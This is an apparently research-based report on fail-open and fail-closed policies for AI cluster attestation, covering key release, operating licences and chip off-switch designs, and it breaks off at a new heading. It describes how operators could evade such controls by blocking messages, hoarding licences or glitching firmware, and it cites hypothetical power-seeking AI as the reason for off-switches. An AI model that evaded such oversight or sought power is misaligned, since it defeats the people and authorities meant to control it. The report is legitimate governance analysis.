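# Fail-Open and Fail-Closed Responses to Failed Attestation in AI Clusters

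## What attestation checks in an AI cluster, and how a check can fail

Attestation lets someone check remotely what a computer is running. A chip produces a signed report of its identity, firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls the hardware) and settings, and another party compares that report with known-good values. An AI cluster is a large group of chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), wired together to train or run AI models. The operator runs the cluster and controls its power and network.

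Attestation matters when somebody doesn't want to rely on the operator's word. A company that puts its model on rented GPUs wants to know that nobody has swapped the firmware for a version that leaks the model. A regulator, or a foreign government that has signed a treaty on AI training, might want to know that the chips still run the firmware that counts or limits their use.

An attestation check can fail or return no result, so the cluster needs a rule for what happens next. A fail-closed rule blocks the chip or job from running, while a fail-open rule lets it keep running and records the event. For one laptop joining an office network, the choice is a minor setting. In a cluster where one training job ties up thousands of chips for weeks, a wrong stop is expensive, and a wrong pass may let through what the check was meant to catch.

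### One GPU, step by step

The standard vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. It is RFC 9334 of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, and it defines three roles. The attester is the device, which produces evidence about itself. The verifier appraises the evidence and issues a signed result. The relying party reads the result and acts on it, for instance by letting the device onto a network or sending it confidential data.

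The verifier uses one policy to decide whether a report is good. The relying party uses a separate policy, which different people may own, to decide what to do with the result. The choice between failing open and failing closed is therefore set in the relying party's policy, and a "fail" result from the verifier doesn't stop anything by itself.

NVIDIA offers attestation for GPUs in its "confidential computing" mode, which shields data on the GPU from whoever controls the host machine. It runs three services for this. The Remote Attestation Service is a cloud verifier. The Reference Integrity Manifest service publishes the reference values, which are the measurements of approved firmware and drivers. The third service reports in real time whether a device's identity certificate is still valid, according to NVIDIA's *API Documentation*.

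Gu, Valdez and colleagues, in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, took the process apart on an H100, a GPU that NVIDIA sells for data centres. In outline it runs like this:

1. At the factory, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into the chip. When the GPU starts, it combines that secret with measurements of its own firmware to derive a second key, which signs reports. A measurement here is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that comes out different if the measured code changes at all.
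2. The verifier fetches a chain of five certificates that ties the signing key back to NVIDIA. It throws away the copy of the top certificate that the driver supplied and uses its own, since a compromised driver could supply a fake. It also asks the certificate-status service whether NVIDIA has revoked any certificate in the chain.
3. The verifier fetches the signed report, which holds 64 measurement records. The report has to contain a random number chosen for this one check, so that nobody can replay last month's clean report.
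4. The verifier reads the driver and firmware versions from the report, downloads the matching reference manifests, checks their signatures, and compares the measurements with the permitted values.
5. If one doesn't match, the verifier concludes that the GPU is not in the expected state. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to "ready", and only then will it run programs in this mode.

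In NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, an attestation result includes an overall pass or fail, a separate result for each sub-check, and a status for each certificate chain: valid, expired, invalid or revoked. A relying party could therefore treat an expired certificate less severely than altered firmware, if its policy makes that distinction.

Network cards and the switches that connect GPUs need checking as well as the GPUs themselves, and each added component is another that can fail a check. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers the cards and switches, and IETF's *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API* shows reference entries for both alongside those for GPU drivers and firmware.

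### A "no" is different from a silence

In a failed check, the verifier returns a negative result. In a missing check, no valid result arrives because the verifier is unreachable, the reply is late, or the last good result has expired. Birkholz and colleagues list three ways for attestation to fail. Evidence that does not satisfy the verifier's policy produces a failed check, and an unreachable verifier produces a missing one. In the third case, the relying party receives a result and rejects it under its own policy. This is a failed check if the contents are at fault. If the result is merely too old, it is a missing check, because the relying party is in the same position as if it had received no result.

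A failed check is evidence about the device, while a missing check is mostly evidence about the path between the device and the verifier, which the operator controls. Gu and colleagues exclude availability from the guarantees of confidential computing and note that whoever controls the host can deny service at will. An operator with something to hide would find it much easier to block a signed report, for example by unplugging a cable, than to forge one.

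Still, most failures of either sort probably have innocent causes. The best-documented one is a repair NVIDIA made to some GPUs of the H100's generation, which had faulty memory channels. NVIDIA permanently switched the bad channels off, which changed the hardware's measurements. Drivers older than version r550.127.05 did not recognise the change as legitimate, so working GPUs failed with a measurement mismatch. NVIDIA told customers that this was not a security vulnerability and that they should upgrade. Under a strict fail-closed rule, each of those failures would have been a false halt, meaning a stop imposed on a compliant cluster.

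*Recurring firmware measurement mismatch at index 9 after VM reboot* (lripoll96, 2026) describes a rented H100 on Google's cloud that failed its check after a reboot on 19 February, passed after a fresh start on 1 March, and failed again after another reboot the next day. Only one firmware measurement was wrong, with the same value both times, and a full stop and start cleared it. The user was still asking for the cause. It looks like a software quirk, but tampering would also produce a firmware measurement mismatch.

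NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists wrong settings, an altered device, altered software and harmful activity as possible causes of the same mismatch, so the error alone does not identify the cause. The guide advises resetting the device, reloading the driver and running the check again. If the problem persists, it advises taking the device out of use and telling the machine's owner, which amounts to failing closed after one retry. An expired certificate calls for a newer version if it belongs to a driver or firmware manifest, and a replacement GPU if it belongs to the device. The Python edition of the guide adds another harmless cause of a mismatch, a GPU left in debugging mode.

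Checks can also go missing for more ordinary reasons, such as when the request for the report times out, the verifier cannot reach the certificate-status service, or a manifest fails to download. NVIDIA's software retries after a network error, then returns an error code if the retries fail. Changes to the services can also interrupt checks. NVIDIA announced that from 15 August 2025 its attestation services would require access keys, and that it would limit the rate of requests arriving without one. On 5 August, according to NVIDIA's *Releases*, the certificate-status service changed the format in which clients present their keys, making it incompatible with older software. These changes could have caused missing checks that month even in a cluster whose operators had changed nothing.

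Running a verifier on site only partly removes the dependence on outside services. Intel's attestation service can use a local verifier for NVIDIA GPUs, but Intel says this verifier still depends on NVIDIA for reference manifests and certificate status. A cluster cut off from the internet would need another way to get both.

Some errors don't fit clearly into either class, and the most common seems to be an unlisted driver. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists the supported combinations of GPU, firmware and driver. If an operator installs a driver with no published reference values, the verifier has nothing to compare the report with. NVIDIA's remote service then returns an error code and an empty result, with no verdict on the GPU. It is sensible to count a definite "no such entry" as a failed check, because the operator is running something that is not on the approved list, and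 a failed download as missing. NVIDIA's remote service has separate codes for the two, but its older command-line tool gives the same message, "could not fetch", whether the file is absent or the network is down.

The numbering of the codes can also mislead. By web convention, codes that start with 5 indicate a server error, and NVIDIA's 5000s do include failed downloads and internal errors. But they also include "certificate revoked", which is about as definite a rejection as the system can give. A policy that treated every code in the 5000s as an outage and let the device through would also admit revoked devices.

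### Open, closed and safe

The term "fail open" can be confusing because it has opposite effects in circuits and valves. An open electrical circuit carries no current, as *What Do NC and NO Mean?* explains, so a breaker that fails open cuts the power. An open valve lets fluid through, so All About Circuits recommends a coolant valve that opens when it loses electricity. Computer security uses the term as it applies to valves, so work continues when a system fails open.

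The term "fail safe" is confusing because its usual meaning in computer security is the opposite of its meaning for door locks. A fail-safe door lock unlocks when it loses power, as iDigHardware's *FAQs about fail safe and fail secure* (2022) explains. A "fail secure" lock needs power to unlock, and NIH's *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020) recommends this type for most doors, except where people need to get in quickly in an emergency. In computer security, "fail safe" has usually meant that a system denies access when something fails.

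That usage goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of their eight design principles is "fail-safe defaults", which they credit to E. Glaser in 1965. It holds that a system should deny access by default and grant it only under specified conditions. They argue mainly that this makes mistakes easier to notice. A bug in a system that grants explicit permission tends to keep out someone who should get in, and that person complains, while a bug in a system that lists exclusions tends to let in someone who shouldn't be there and who won't complain. RFC 9334 keeps the same default, since a relying party does not treat a device as compliant until an authentic result satisfies its policy.

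The same paper describes an early form of fail open. Saltzer and Schroeder call it "compromise recording", which means making sure that a breach leaves a trace rather than preventing it. Their example is a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock, where a thief can get at the papers but has to damage the cabinet to do it. They thought this approach seldom suited computers, because a clever attacker can undo the damage and erase the records of it. They also raised, but did not resolve, a problem that also applies to running clusters. When an owner revokes access to a file that someone is using, letting the user finish may be unacceptable, but cutting the user off at once may "severely disrupt the user".

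Massacci challenges the principle itself in a newer paper, *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, arguing that denial is safe only when the system's job is to give out information. When software controls physical things, refusal can cause harm. In the Finnish city of Lappeenranta, an attack flooded a heating system's internet connection. The attack did not touch the heaters, but they could no longer contact their home server, so they repeatedly rebooted to restore the link until the heating shut down. Residents had a freezing week. In this report's terms, the fail-closed response to a missing check caused the damage.

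When a training cluster stops, the job can resume from its last saved copy, and the loss is time and money, perhaps a lot of both. The case for failing closed is weaker for a cluster that answers live requests from a hospital or a power company, because stopping it cuts off a service they may need right away.

### When to check, and how much to stop

Every policy has to specify when the check happens. NVIDIA's procedure ends with the switch to "ready", so it is a start-up check. Failing closed at that point does little harm, since there is no work in progress to lose. But a start-up result doesn't show what state the device is in three weeks later. Birkholz and colleagues address this by having the policy set an expiry threshold, after which a result no longer counts. Even a fresh result can be slightly misleading, because the device might change state just after the check, and a new signature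 can cover values that the device recorded at boot.

The alternative is to check repeatedly during the run. RFC 9334 describes a watchdog timer, placed in a protected part of a device, that forces a reboot unless fresh results arrive regularly. The timer is meant to rescue machines from malware that blocks reboots and holds them to ransom. In a cluster, the same design could halt work whenever the network fails, so repeated checks usually need a grace period, the time a device may keep running after its last successful check. With hourly checks and a grace period of four hours, an operator who misses one check has three hours to restore the connection.

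The policy must also specify what stops when a check fails: one chip, the server that holds it (often with eight GPUs), or the whole job. The attestation architecture in RFC 9334 tends to lead to larger units. It treats a machine made of several attesters as a composite device, whose trustworthiness depends on all its parts, and one lead component may collect the evidence for the rest. If the policy treats an eight-GPU server this way, one GPU that fails its check causes all eight to fail.

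In training, the choice between a server and a job is smaller than it looks, because large training runs are normally synchronous. In the simplest version, each of $N$ servers holds a copy of the model and works on its own slice of the data. Server $i$ computes a gradient $g_i$, a list of the small changes that would improve the model on that slice. The servers then exchange gradients, average them, and all make the same update to the model's parameters $w$:

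$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Nobody can begin step $t+1$ until the sum is complete. If a policy halts one server out of 1,000, the other 999 finish their slices and wait for a number that is not coming. Very large models make this worse, since no single server can hold the whole model, and a halted server may take a piece of it away.

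The operator can recover by swapping in a spare server, or by dividing the work among the remaining ones, and reloading the last saved copy. In the ordinary set-up, the whole job still stops first, and the cluster has to redo all the work done since that copy was saved. So a rule that formally stops one server interrupts the whole job in practice, and the total disruption depends heavily on how often checks fail. When servers are answering users' requests instead, separate groups usually handle separate requests, so losing one server removes roughly that server's share of capacity, or its group's share if the model spans several servers.

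### Who bears the loss

RFC 9334 gives the example of a manufacturer that releases its model, or the key to decrypt it, only after attestation succeeds. If the check wrongly passes, the model can be stolen, and reviewing the logs later won't recover it, whereas a wrong refusal interrupts service for some hours. Most model owners should therefore prefer to fail closed, at least before the model has reached the device.

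The operator, by contrast, loses more from a false halt than from a wrong pass. A false halt leaves it with idle chips, a power bill and a late job. A wrong pass may do it little harm unless there is an intruder in its cluster, and a cheating operator wants the wrong pass. Honest and dishonest operators will therefore both ask for leniency, so an outsider can't use the request to tell them apart.

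If a cluster fails open, it may accumulate unattested compute, meaning computation done while no valid attestation result was in force. A regulator or treaty partner then loses knowledge of what the cluster was doing, since a log can show that the gap lasted nine days without showing what the chips did in that time. A false halt does the regulator almost no direct harm, because the losses fall on the operator and its customers. Because the regulator is harmed mainly by failing open, it will tend to set the rule too strictly. A treaty partner has somewhat more reason for restraint, since the government whose cluster it wrongly stopped may be able to stop one of the partner's clusters.

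## Halting by withholding decryption keys

Confidential computing already has a fail-closed rule that does not require a way to switch off the chip. A model's owner sends the model to someone else's machines in encrypted form and provides the decryption key only after the machines pass attestation. This is called key release. If the check fails or no answer comes, the key is withheld and the model remains unreadable.

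Demand for key release comes from companies that want to run a proprietary model on their own premises. The *Introduction* page of a 2026 NVIDIA reference architecture (a design for others to build from) describes the commercial problem. A vendor can protect its model by serving it from its own cloud, but then customers have to send their data out. If the vendor hands over the weights, the numbers the model has learned, the customer can copy them. Key release is meant to let a customer such as a bank run the model in its own building without being able to copy it.

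### From encrypted model to running service

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* has twelve steps, several of them preparation. Red Hat, a software company with its own version of the system, documents the exchange of messages in more detail. Together they come to this:

1. The model owner encrypts the weights and writes a release policy, which sets out the hardware, software and settings that a machine must have before it gets the key. The encrypted weights can then sit on ordinary storage.
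2. The operator starts the workload inside a confidential virtual machine, a sealed-off part of a server whose memory the operator cannot read.
3. A small program inside that machine asks a key broker for the key. The broker replies with a fresh random number for the report to include.
4. The program collects signed evidence from the CPU and the GPU, along with measurements of the software around them, and sends it all back.
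5. The broker passes the evidence to a verifier. In Red Hat's version the verifier checks the CPU itself and forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's remote service.
6. The broker applies the release policy to the verifier's result. Red Hat's default policy requires a positive result for both the CPU and the GPU. If either falls short, the broker returns an error and no key.
7. If both pass, the broker sends the key over an encrypted channel. The workload decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts to answer requests.

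The operator's own network carries all these messages, so the model key must be protected in transit. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes a design in which the machine includes a temporary public key in its signed evidence. The key service encrypts the model key with that public key, so only the machine that produced the evidence can decrypt it.

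An operator can block any of these messages but gains nothing from it, because a blocked request produces no key. The key service can therefore treat a missing check like a failed one without creating a loophole. When the key service is down, failing open is impossible unless somebody has left a spare key with the operator, which would defeat the purpose of withholding keys.

The drawback is that more components have to work. In Red Hat's version, an outage at NVIDIA's remote service would block the key's release even if the model owner's broker were working normally.

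### What has to fail closed

NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists the checks that an installer should run on a new system, with the result that each must produce. The main refusals are these:

| Condition | Required result |
|---|---|
| The workload, the virtual machine's software or the runtime policy is not an approved version | The workload gets no key |
| Launch settings differ from the approved build | The workload gets no key |
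| The GPU is not in confidential-computing mode | Launch, attestation or key release fails closed |
| Attestation collateral is missing or out of date | Attestation fails before key release |
| The attestation or key service is down, or its policy refuses | The workload fails closed, with an error that the operator can act on |
| The model provider has disabled the key | Decryption fails at start-up |
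| Someone tries to open a debugger or copy the memory | The attempt fails, or goes through an emergency procedure that exposes neither model nor key |

NVIDIA repeats these tests almost unchanged for virtual machines that run without Kubernetes, the software that most clusters use to assign work to servers. The tests are requirements, and the appendix gives no figures on how often a healthy machine would encounter them.

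Collateral means the certificates and other supporting data that a verifier needs to judge a report. Withholding the key is hardest to defend when collateral has expired, since often somebody just forgot to renew it. The reference architecture nonetheless treats expired collateral as strictly as altered firmware. This is reasonable because a verifier using last month's list of revoked certificates would pass a device whose certificate NVIDIA revoked last week. But it also means that a cluster whose only fault is a lapsed certificate gets no key, and its customers get no service until someone fixes it.

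Neither the outage test nor the test for an unapproved workload yields a key, but the operator sees a different message in each case. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* requires the key service to report one of three outcomes: a release, a denial or a "dependency error", meaning that something it relies on has failed. The operator can therefore tell whether the check failed or was never completed, which matters for the repair.

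Trustee, the open-source verifier and key broker behind one of these designs, also defaults to refusal, rejecting any client that hasn't presented valid evidence. The setup guide in NVIDIA's *Attestation* has new users check that the installation works by sending a request that should be refused.

### Restarting without a key

Operators need some way to get a broken service running again. Emergency overrides, known in computer security as "break-glass" procedures, often give the user wide powers for a short time. The one in NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* is much narrower. It lets the platform operator restart, delete, move or replace the workload, but doesn't provide a decrypted key or a way to log in past the model provider's controls. The replacement has to pass attestation like any other machine.

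The rule gets stricter if the emergency repair changes something that attestation measures. The old policy then stops releasing production keys, and key release resumes only after someone has reviewed, approved and registered the new measurement. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* lists drivers, the kernel, start-up code and the program that serves the model among the measured parts, which covers most of what an engineer would change in an emergency.

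NVIDIA's repair of faulty memory channels made healthy GPUs fail attestation under older drivers. The fix was a newer driver, which changes the measurements, so under this rule an operator who installed it promptly would still be refused keys until the approval came through. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* helps a little by telling the parties to keep the old reference values when they update the workload's software. The operator can then go back to a version that still gets keys, but that doesn't help if the old version was the problem.

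The delay is deliberate. If an emergency could waive the approval, a thief inside the operator's company would only have to cause an emergency.

### Why refusal is the cheaper mistake

The owner can correct a wrong refusal by releasing the key later, but can't recover a stolen model. Suppose that a machine has failed to prove its state. Let $q$ be the probability that it would leak the model if it received the key, $L$ the owner's loss from a leak, and $D$ the owner's loss from the outage. The owner should refuse when

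$$qL > D, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q > \frac{D}{L}.$$

If a model is worth \$1 billion and an outage costs \$200,000 (both figures are illustrative), withholding the keys is the better choice whenever the chance of a leak is above 1 in 5,000. After a firmware mismatch, the chance could easily be higher than that, even if most mismatches are innocent.

I think the best argument for failing closed on outages as well as on bad results is that a thief could otherwise get the keys by causing an outage. Networks go down often and thieves are rare, but the probability $q$ that a missing check indicates theft depends on the broker's rule. If the broker released keys whenever the verifier didn't respond, thieves would block the response, and missing checks would no longer be mostly innocent. This argument doesn't depend on any particular estimate of how common theft is.

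The outage cost $D$ in this sum is only the model owner's share. Much of the total cost falls on the customer, who has no say in the decision. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a design, built with the security company Fortanix, in which the model provider controls the key policy while the customer controls infrastructure and availability. The owner will therefore tend to withhold keys more readily than if it bore the whole cost. On the other side of the sum, $L$ shrinks over time, since a stolen model is worth less once better ones are on sale.

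The argument also assumes that only authorized people can change the release policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an intruder who takes over the model owner's administrator account at a cloud provider, edits the policy and decrypts the weights without attesting anything. They suggest that the owner could run the key service on its own machine or inside the protected environment, though both are harder to build. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a compromised key-release administrator and physical attacks as threats the architecture does not protect against.

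### A job that already has its key

NVIDIA's outage test requires the workload to fail closed when the key service goes down, but the operator's warning is a refused or failed key request. A service that loaded its model last week isn't requesting a key, so the test does not appear to cover it. The test for a disabled key also places the failure "during boot or startup". It also prohibits running with "stale access", which could be read as requiring running copies to stop, but it includes no step for stopping them.

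The rest of the design doesn't specify whether a running job must stop when the verifier goes down. The twelve-step flow ends when the service starts taking traffic. The change-control rules include an emergency measure that stops key release for suspect workloads, but they don't mention workloads that already hold a key. NVIDIA's *Limitations and Open Questions*, last updated on 1 June 2026, doesn't mention them either.

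A job that is already running will most likely keep running if the decryption keys are withheld. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes the attestation handshake as "typically a one-time startup event". Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that owners of particularly risky models keep the key service offline and connect it only when a machine needs to decrypt the weights. This would work only if running jobs did not have to keep contacting the service.

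An outage of the key service would then halt servers gradually, because any server that crashes or reboots loses the decrypted weights and has to request the key again. If each of 100 servers restarts about once every 50 days, a five-day outage would halt roughly ten of them. Using the operator's emergency power to restart a workload would backfire during the outage, because a healthy server that restarted couldn't get the key and would halt.

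The same gap is worse for the model owner in a real attack. Suppose the owner learns on Tuesday that a firmware version leaks memory. It can refuse new keys at once, but copies that started on Monday still have theirs, and the operator decides when to restart them. Fortanix's system offers signed "heartbeats" from a running program, but they are optional and presented as a monitoring tool. The certificate that a program receives after passing attestation lasts 90 days, according to Fortanix's *What is the structure of Cert Chain?*, so waiting for it to expire would be a very slow way to stop a running copy.

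Stopping a running job takes a separate mechanism, which NVIDIA has built for a different product, NVFlare. NVFlare is software for federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. *IP Protection Security Architecture with FLARE and Confidential Computing* describes a design in which a single attestation at boot releases the disk key and the application is responsible for any continuing checks. According to NVFlare's *Confidential Computing*, the application does run these checks. Each site regularly produces new attestation tokens, and every participant checks everyone else's. If one site fails a check, the whole system shuts down.

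By default, NVFlare repeats the check every 600 seconds and treats an expired token as a failure. The version 2.7.0 code let users choose whether a failure stopped the whole system or only the job, with stopping only the job as the default. This is fail-closed applied to work in progress. Unlike a start-up check, it can interrupt everyone's training when one site cannot renew its token, for example because of a bad connection.

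NVIDIA's reference architecture is for inference, or running a finished model, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave training out of their paper. The deployments can also be small. Red Hat's version currently allows one confidential GPU per container, so withholding a key from a container idles one GPU, while halting a large training run could idle thousands.

### When the party that wants the halt has no secret

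Key release works because of the model owner's incentives. The owner wants to keep the weights secret, so it has every reason to guard the decryption key. It also wants paying customers, so it has some reason to avoid needless refusals. The operator needs the key to run the model, and only the owner can provide it.

A regulator that wants to halt a company's training run is in a much weaker position than a model owner using another company's cluster, who would never help the operator bypass the check. Here the owner and the operator are the same company. It usually owns the model, the code and the data, and often the cluster as well, so it has no reason to hide the weights from itself. If the rules required it to keep them encrypted under a key that the regulator held, it could save an unencrypted copy beforehand and run that.

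Withholding a key also stops only the model that needs it. The GPU still works, so the operator can load something else. To stop the chip itself, a regulator would have to make the chip depend on something the regulator controls, such as an operating licence that expires.

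## Halting when an operating licence runs out

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that a remote off switch is only reliable if it works by withholding permission, because an order to stop has to reach the chip over the operator's network, where the operator can block it. In their design, the chip needs an operating licence, a signed permission that runs out after a set time or a set amount of work. Whoever issues the licences can halt the chip by not sending another.

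An operator can keep its chips running by cutting the network to block a stop order, but if the chips need licence renewals, cutting the network halts them once the current licence expires. It also blocks key release, but that has no effect once the model has loaded. An expiring licence stops the chip even in the middle of a job, whatever model it is running.

Stop orders are still useful against companies that obey the law. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, July 2026) describes a US bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the throttling or shutdown of models that cost $100 million or more to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day. A company with offices and bank accounts in the United States would probably comply. Petrie and colleagues also consider harder cases, such as terrorist groups that don't care about punishment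 and states strong enough to resist it.

The case for the switch is that some training runs would be too dangerous to let finish. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "pause button" for AI training that includes expiring licences. They want dangerous development to be "not only illegal but logistically and technically infeasible". They argue that oversight may come too late if it begins when a company deploys a model, because the model could already be beyond anyone's control.

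Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives the example of an AI company discovering that a common way of building AI produces systems that seek power and can develop biological weapons. Governments would then want to stop many clusters quickly, including some they couldn't find. A chip that needs a current licence halts by itself when the licence runs out, even if it has been smuggled and sits in a shielded room with no internet connection, where an order to stop couldn't reach it.

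The authority that issues licences can make renewal depend on an attestation check. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest renewing only after auditors have received evidence that the operator kept to the agreed rules. With such a rule, the chip receives no new licence if the check fails or is missing, and it cannot distinguish a refusal from a broken cable. Only the authority can treat a missing check differently from a failed one, for example by signing anyway when it knows that its own verifier is down.

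### The firmware licence of 2024

The simplest design needs no new hardware. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, proposed adding a licence check to the firmware of existing chips such as the H100, and thought that chips with common security features could support it within a year. It would have worked like this:

1. The regulator signs a small file that names one chip and contains a licence number and an allowance, counted in clock cycles. Petrie's sample licence allows $10^{15}$ cycles, which is just under a week for a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second.
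2. When the chip starts up, it searches its memory for an unused licence. It checks the signature, the chip's identity, and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
3. If there is no valid licence, the chip reports this and does no computing.
4. If there is one, the chip permanently records the number, so that nobody can use the licence twice, and adds the allowance to a meter.
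5. The meter counts down while the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and searches for the next licence.

Switching the chip off erases the rest of the current licence. This does limited harm because the chip can store several licences and start the next one when it boots, even without a connection to the regulator.

Stored licences also weaken the off switch. An owner with ten one-week licences could run the chip for another ten weeks after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie proposes requiring attestation that the chip has used its old licences before the regulator issues more.

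Memory also limits how short a licence can be. The safest place to record used licences is a set of microscopic fuses that the chip can blow but never restore, and Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds to spare. With 100 spare fuses, one fuse per licence and a working life of five years, each licence would have to last about 18 days. A regulator who refused to renew a licence might then wait up to 18 days for the chip to stop.

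Firmware is also easier to attack than circuitry. Petrie and Aarne describe a common method in which an attacker installs altered firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment it checks the signature. Petrie thought such attacks would be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. This is plausible for a smuggler, but less plausible for a government that had a few years to practise.

### The embedded off-switch of 2025

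Petrie's later design moves the check into the chip's circuits and repeats it thousands of times. Small circuits called security blocks sit all over the chip, and each controls something that the chip needs in order to work, such as adding numbers or routing data. Each block runs through these steps independently:

1. When the power comes on, the block's usage allowance is zero, and the logic it controls doesn't work.
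2. The block generates a fresh random number, and the chip sends it to the licensing authority, probably by way of the owner.
3. If the authority approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits and, if it is authentic, raises the allowance by a set amount.
5. The allowance falls by one with each operation. When it reaches zero, the block halts its logic and the chip stops working properly.

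The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old licence, as it does in an attestation report. The chip also holds no secret to steal, because the blocks store only the public key, which can be used to check signatures but not to produce them.

Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, mostly for checking signatures, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million. An H100 has 80 billion, so the blocks would take up about 0.5% of its area.

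An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them. Petrie notes that this reverses the usual position in computer security, where the defender has to succeed every time and the attacker only once. The design is meant to stop the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, mainly by a secret project with perhaps $1 billion to spend. Petrie treats stopping a government that openly attacks its own chips as a more ambitious goal.

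*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classes embedded off-switches and hardware-enforced licensing as technically plausible but without a working prototype. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with new built-in security hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. In an emergency before then, withholding a licence would not halt most of the world's AI chips.

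US lawmakers are considering a less demanding measure, the Chip Security Act, which would require makers or owners of advanced chips to verify where the chips are, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). An industry group that includes NVIDIA called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but a congressman who supports the bill said that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could track its chips. Tracking doesn't halt chips, but its strictest version, in which a GPU sends out signals that reveal its location, would give them the kind of regular channel to an outside party that licences also need.

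*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) calls a full-chip kill switch too drastic, since it would disrupt other work on the same system and many threats don't require a complete halt. This objection applies even if the switch works perfectly. Some designs address it by letting a chip with an expired licence continue in a reduced mode.

### What an outage does to a cluster

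If a cluster loses its connection to the licensing authority, compliant chips start to run down their allowances. Petrie proposes issuing licences that last for days, so that the operator has time to repair the link, and planning other routes in advance, such as a satellite connection or a person carrying a storage device. If each of 10,000 blocks on a chip sends a 16-byte request, a cluster of 16,384 GPUs has about 2.6 gigabytes to deliver, which fits on a memory stick. Operators who keep a cluster off the internet for security may still dislike the idea, because anything that regularly leaves the building could carry stolen data.

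The length of the licence is in effect a grace period for every operator, including one the authority wants to halt. Suppose the authority tops up each chip twice a day to five days' worth of work. An honest cluster can then survive an outage of at least four and a half days if nothing restarts, but the authority may have to wait five days for a cluster to halt. Cutting the allowance to one day makes the halt much faster but leaves an honest operator as little as 12 hours to fix a fault. Any operator could stretch the allowance by running the chips more slowly, because the blocks count operations rather than hours.

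A long licence doesn't keep a server running after a restart. The allowance goes back to zero whenever the chip loses power, and the random number in the next request doesn't exist until the chip is on again, so nobody can sign a spare licence in advance. If the verifier goes down for two days and the authority won't sign without a passed check, a server that restarts in the first hour stays out of service for the other 47, while an identical server that didn't restart keeps running on its old allowance.

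As when a key service goes down, the loss depends on how often servers restart. If $N$ servers restart at random, once every $m$ days on average, then an outage of $T$ days leaves about this many dark by the end:

$$N\left(1 - e^{-T/m}\right)$$

A cluster of 16,384 GPUs with eight per server has 2,048 servers. If each server restarts once every 50 days (an illustrative figure that covers repairs and updates that cut the power), a two-day outage takes about 80 servers, or 640 GPUs, offline. If each restarts once every 150 days, the outage takes about 27 servers offline.

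Losing even four per cent of the cluster can disrupt a synchronous training job, which needs a replacement for every server it loses. At the higher rate, the cluster loses about 41 servers on the first day. An operator with 40 licensed spares would run out that evening, and the job would have to shrink or wait.

During the outage, engineers would also be unable to use a common repair. A full stop and start fixed the rented H100's firmware mismatch, but it would leave a licensed chip with no allowance.

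A site-wide power cut is far worse. If the power fails for one minute and the backup supply doesn't hold, all 2,048 servers restart with an allowance of zero, and the entire cluster stays halted until the authority can sign again. A two-day halt loses about 786,000 GPU-hours, worth about $1.6 million at an illustrative rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, not counting harm to customers who depended on the service. The two failures may well happen together, since a storm that brings down a power line can also cut the network.

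Recovery would take hours even after the connection returned. Each block needs its own licence, so the authority would receive about 164 million requests from this cluster alone. Signing 10,000 licences a second would take four and a half hours, or longer if the same storm had hit other sites.

Petrie's design discards the allowance at power-off because keeping a balance while the power is off would require memory that the chip can update but an attacker can't rewrite. Without such memory, the owner could save a copy of a full balance and restore it every week.

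A variant of the block that uses a counter in permanent memory instead of a random number might solve the restart problem. Petrie suggests the counter as protection against faulty random number generators. Because the counter's next value is predictable, the authority could sign one spare licence ahead of time, and a restarted server could use it with the network down. Owners could hoard spares, as they could in the 2024 design, but a limit of one per chip would keep the extra running time to the length of one licence.

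Another variant avoids cryptography altogether, but each restart permanently uses up one of a limited number of licences. Each licence reveals part of a secret stored in the block, and Petrie allows for roughly 100 licences over five years. Monthly renewals take 60 of those, which leaves 40 for restarts, or eight a year. A server that restarts every 50 days would stay just within that limit.

Supporters of the off-switch can defend halting a cluster for two days with the same test as for withholding a model key. The test supports fail-closed licences much better when the authority has some specific ground for suspicion than when a connection has merely dropped. If a dangerous training run would do $1 trillion of harm, a halt costing $1.6 million is worth imposing on any cluster with more than about a 1.6 in a million chance of such a run. But nobody can estimate probabilities that small,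 and a threshold that low would justify halting nearly everyone.

### Permanent disablement after tampering

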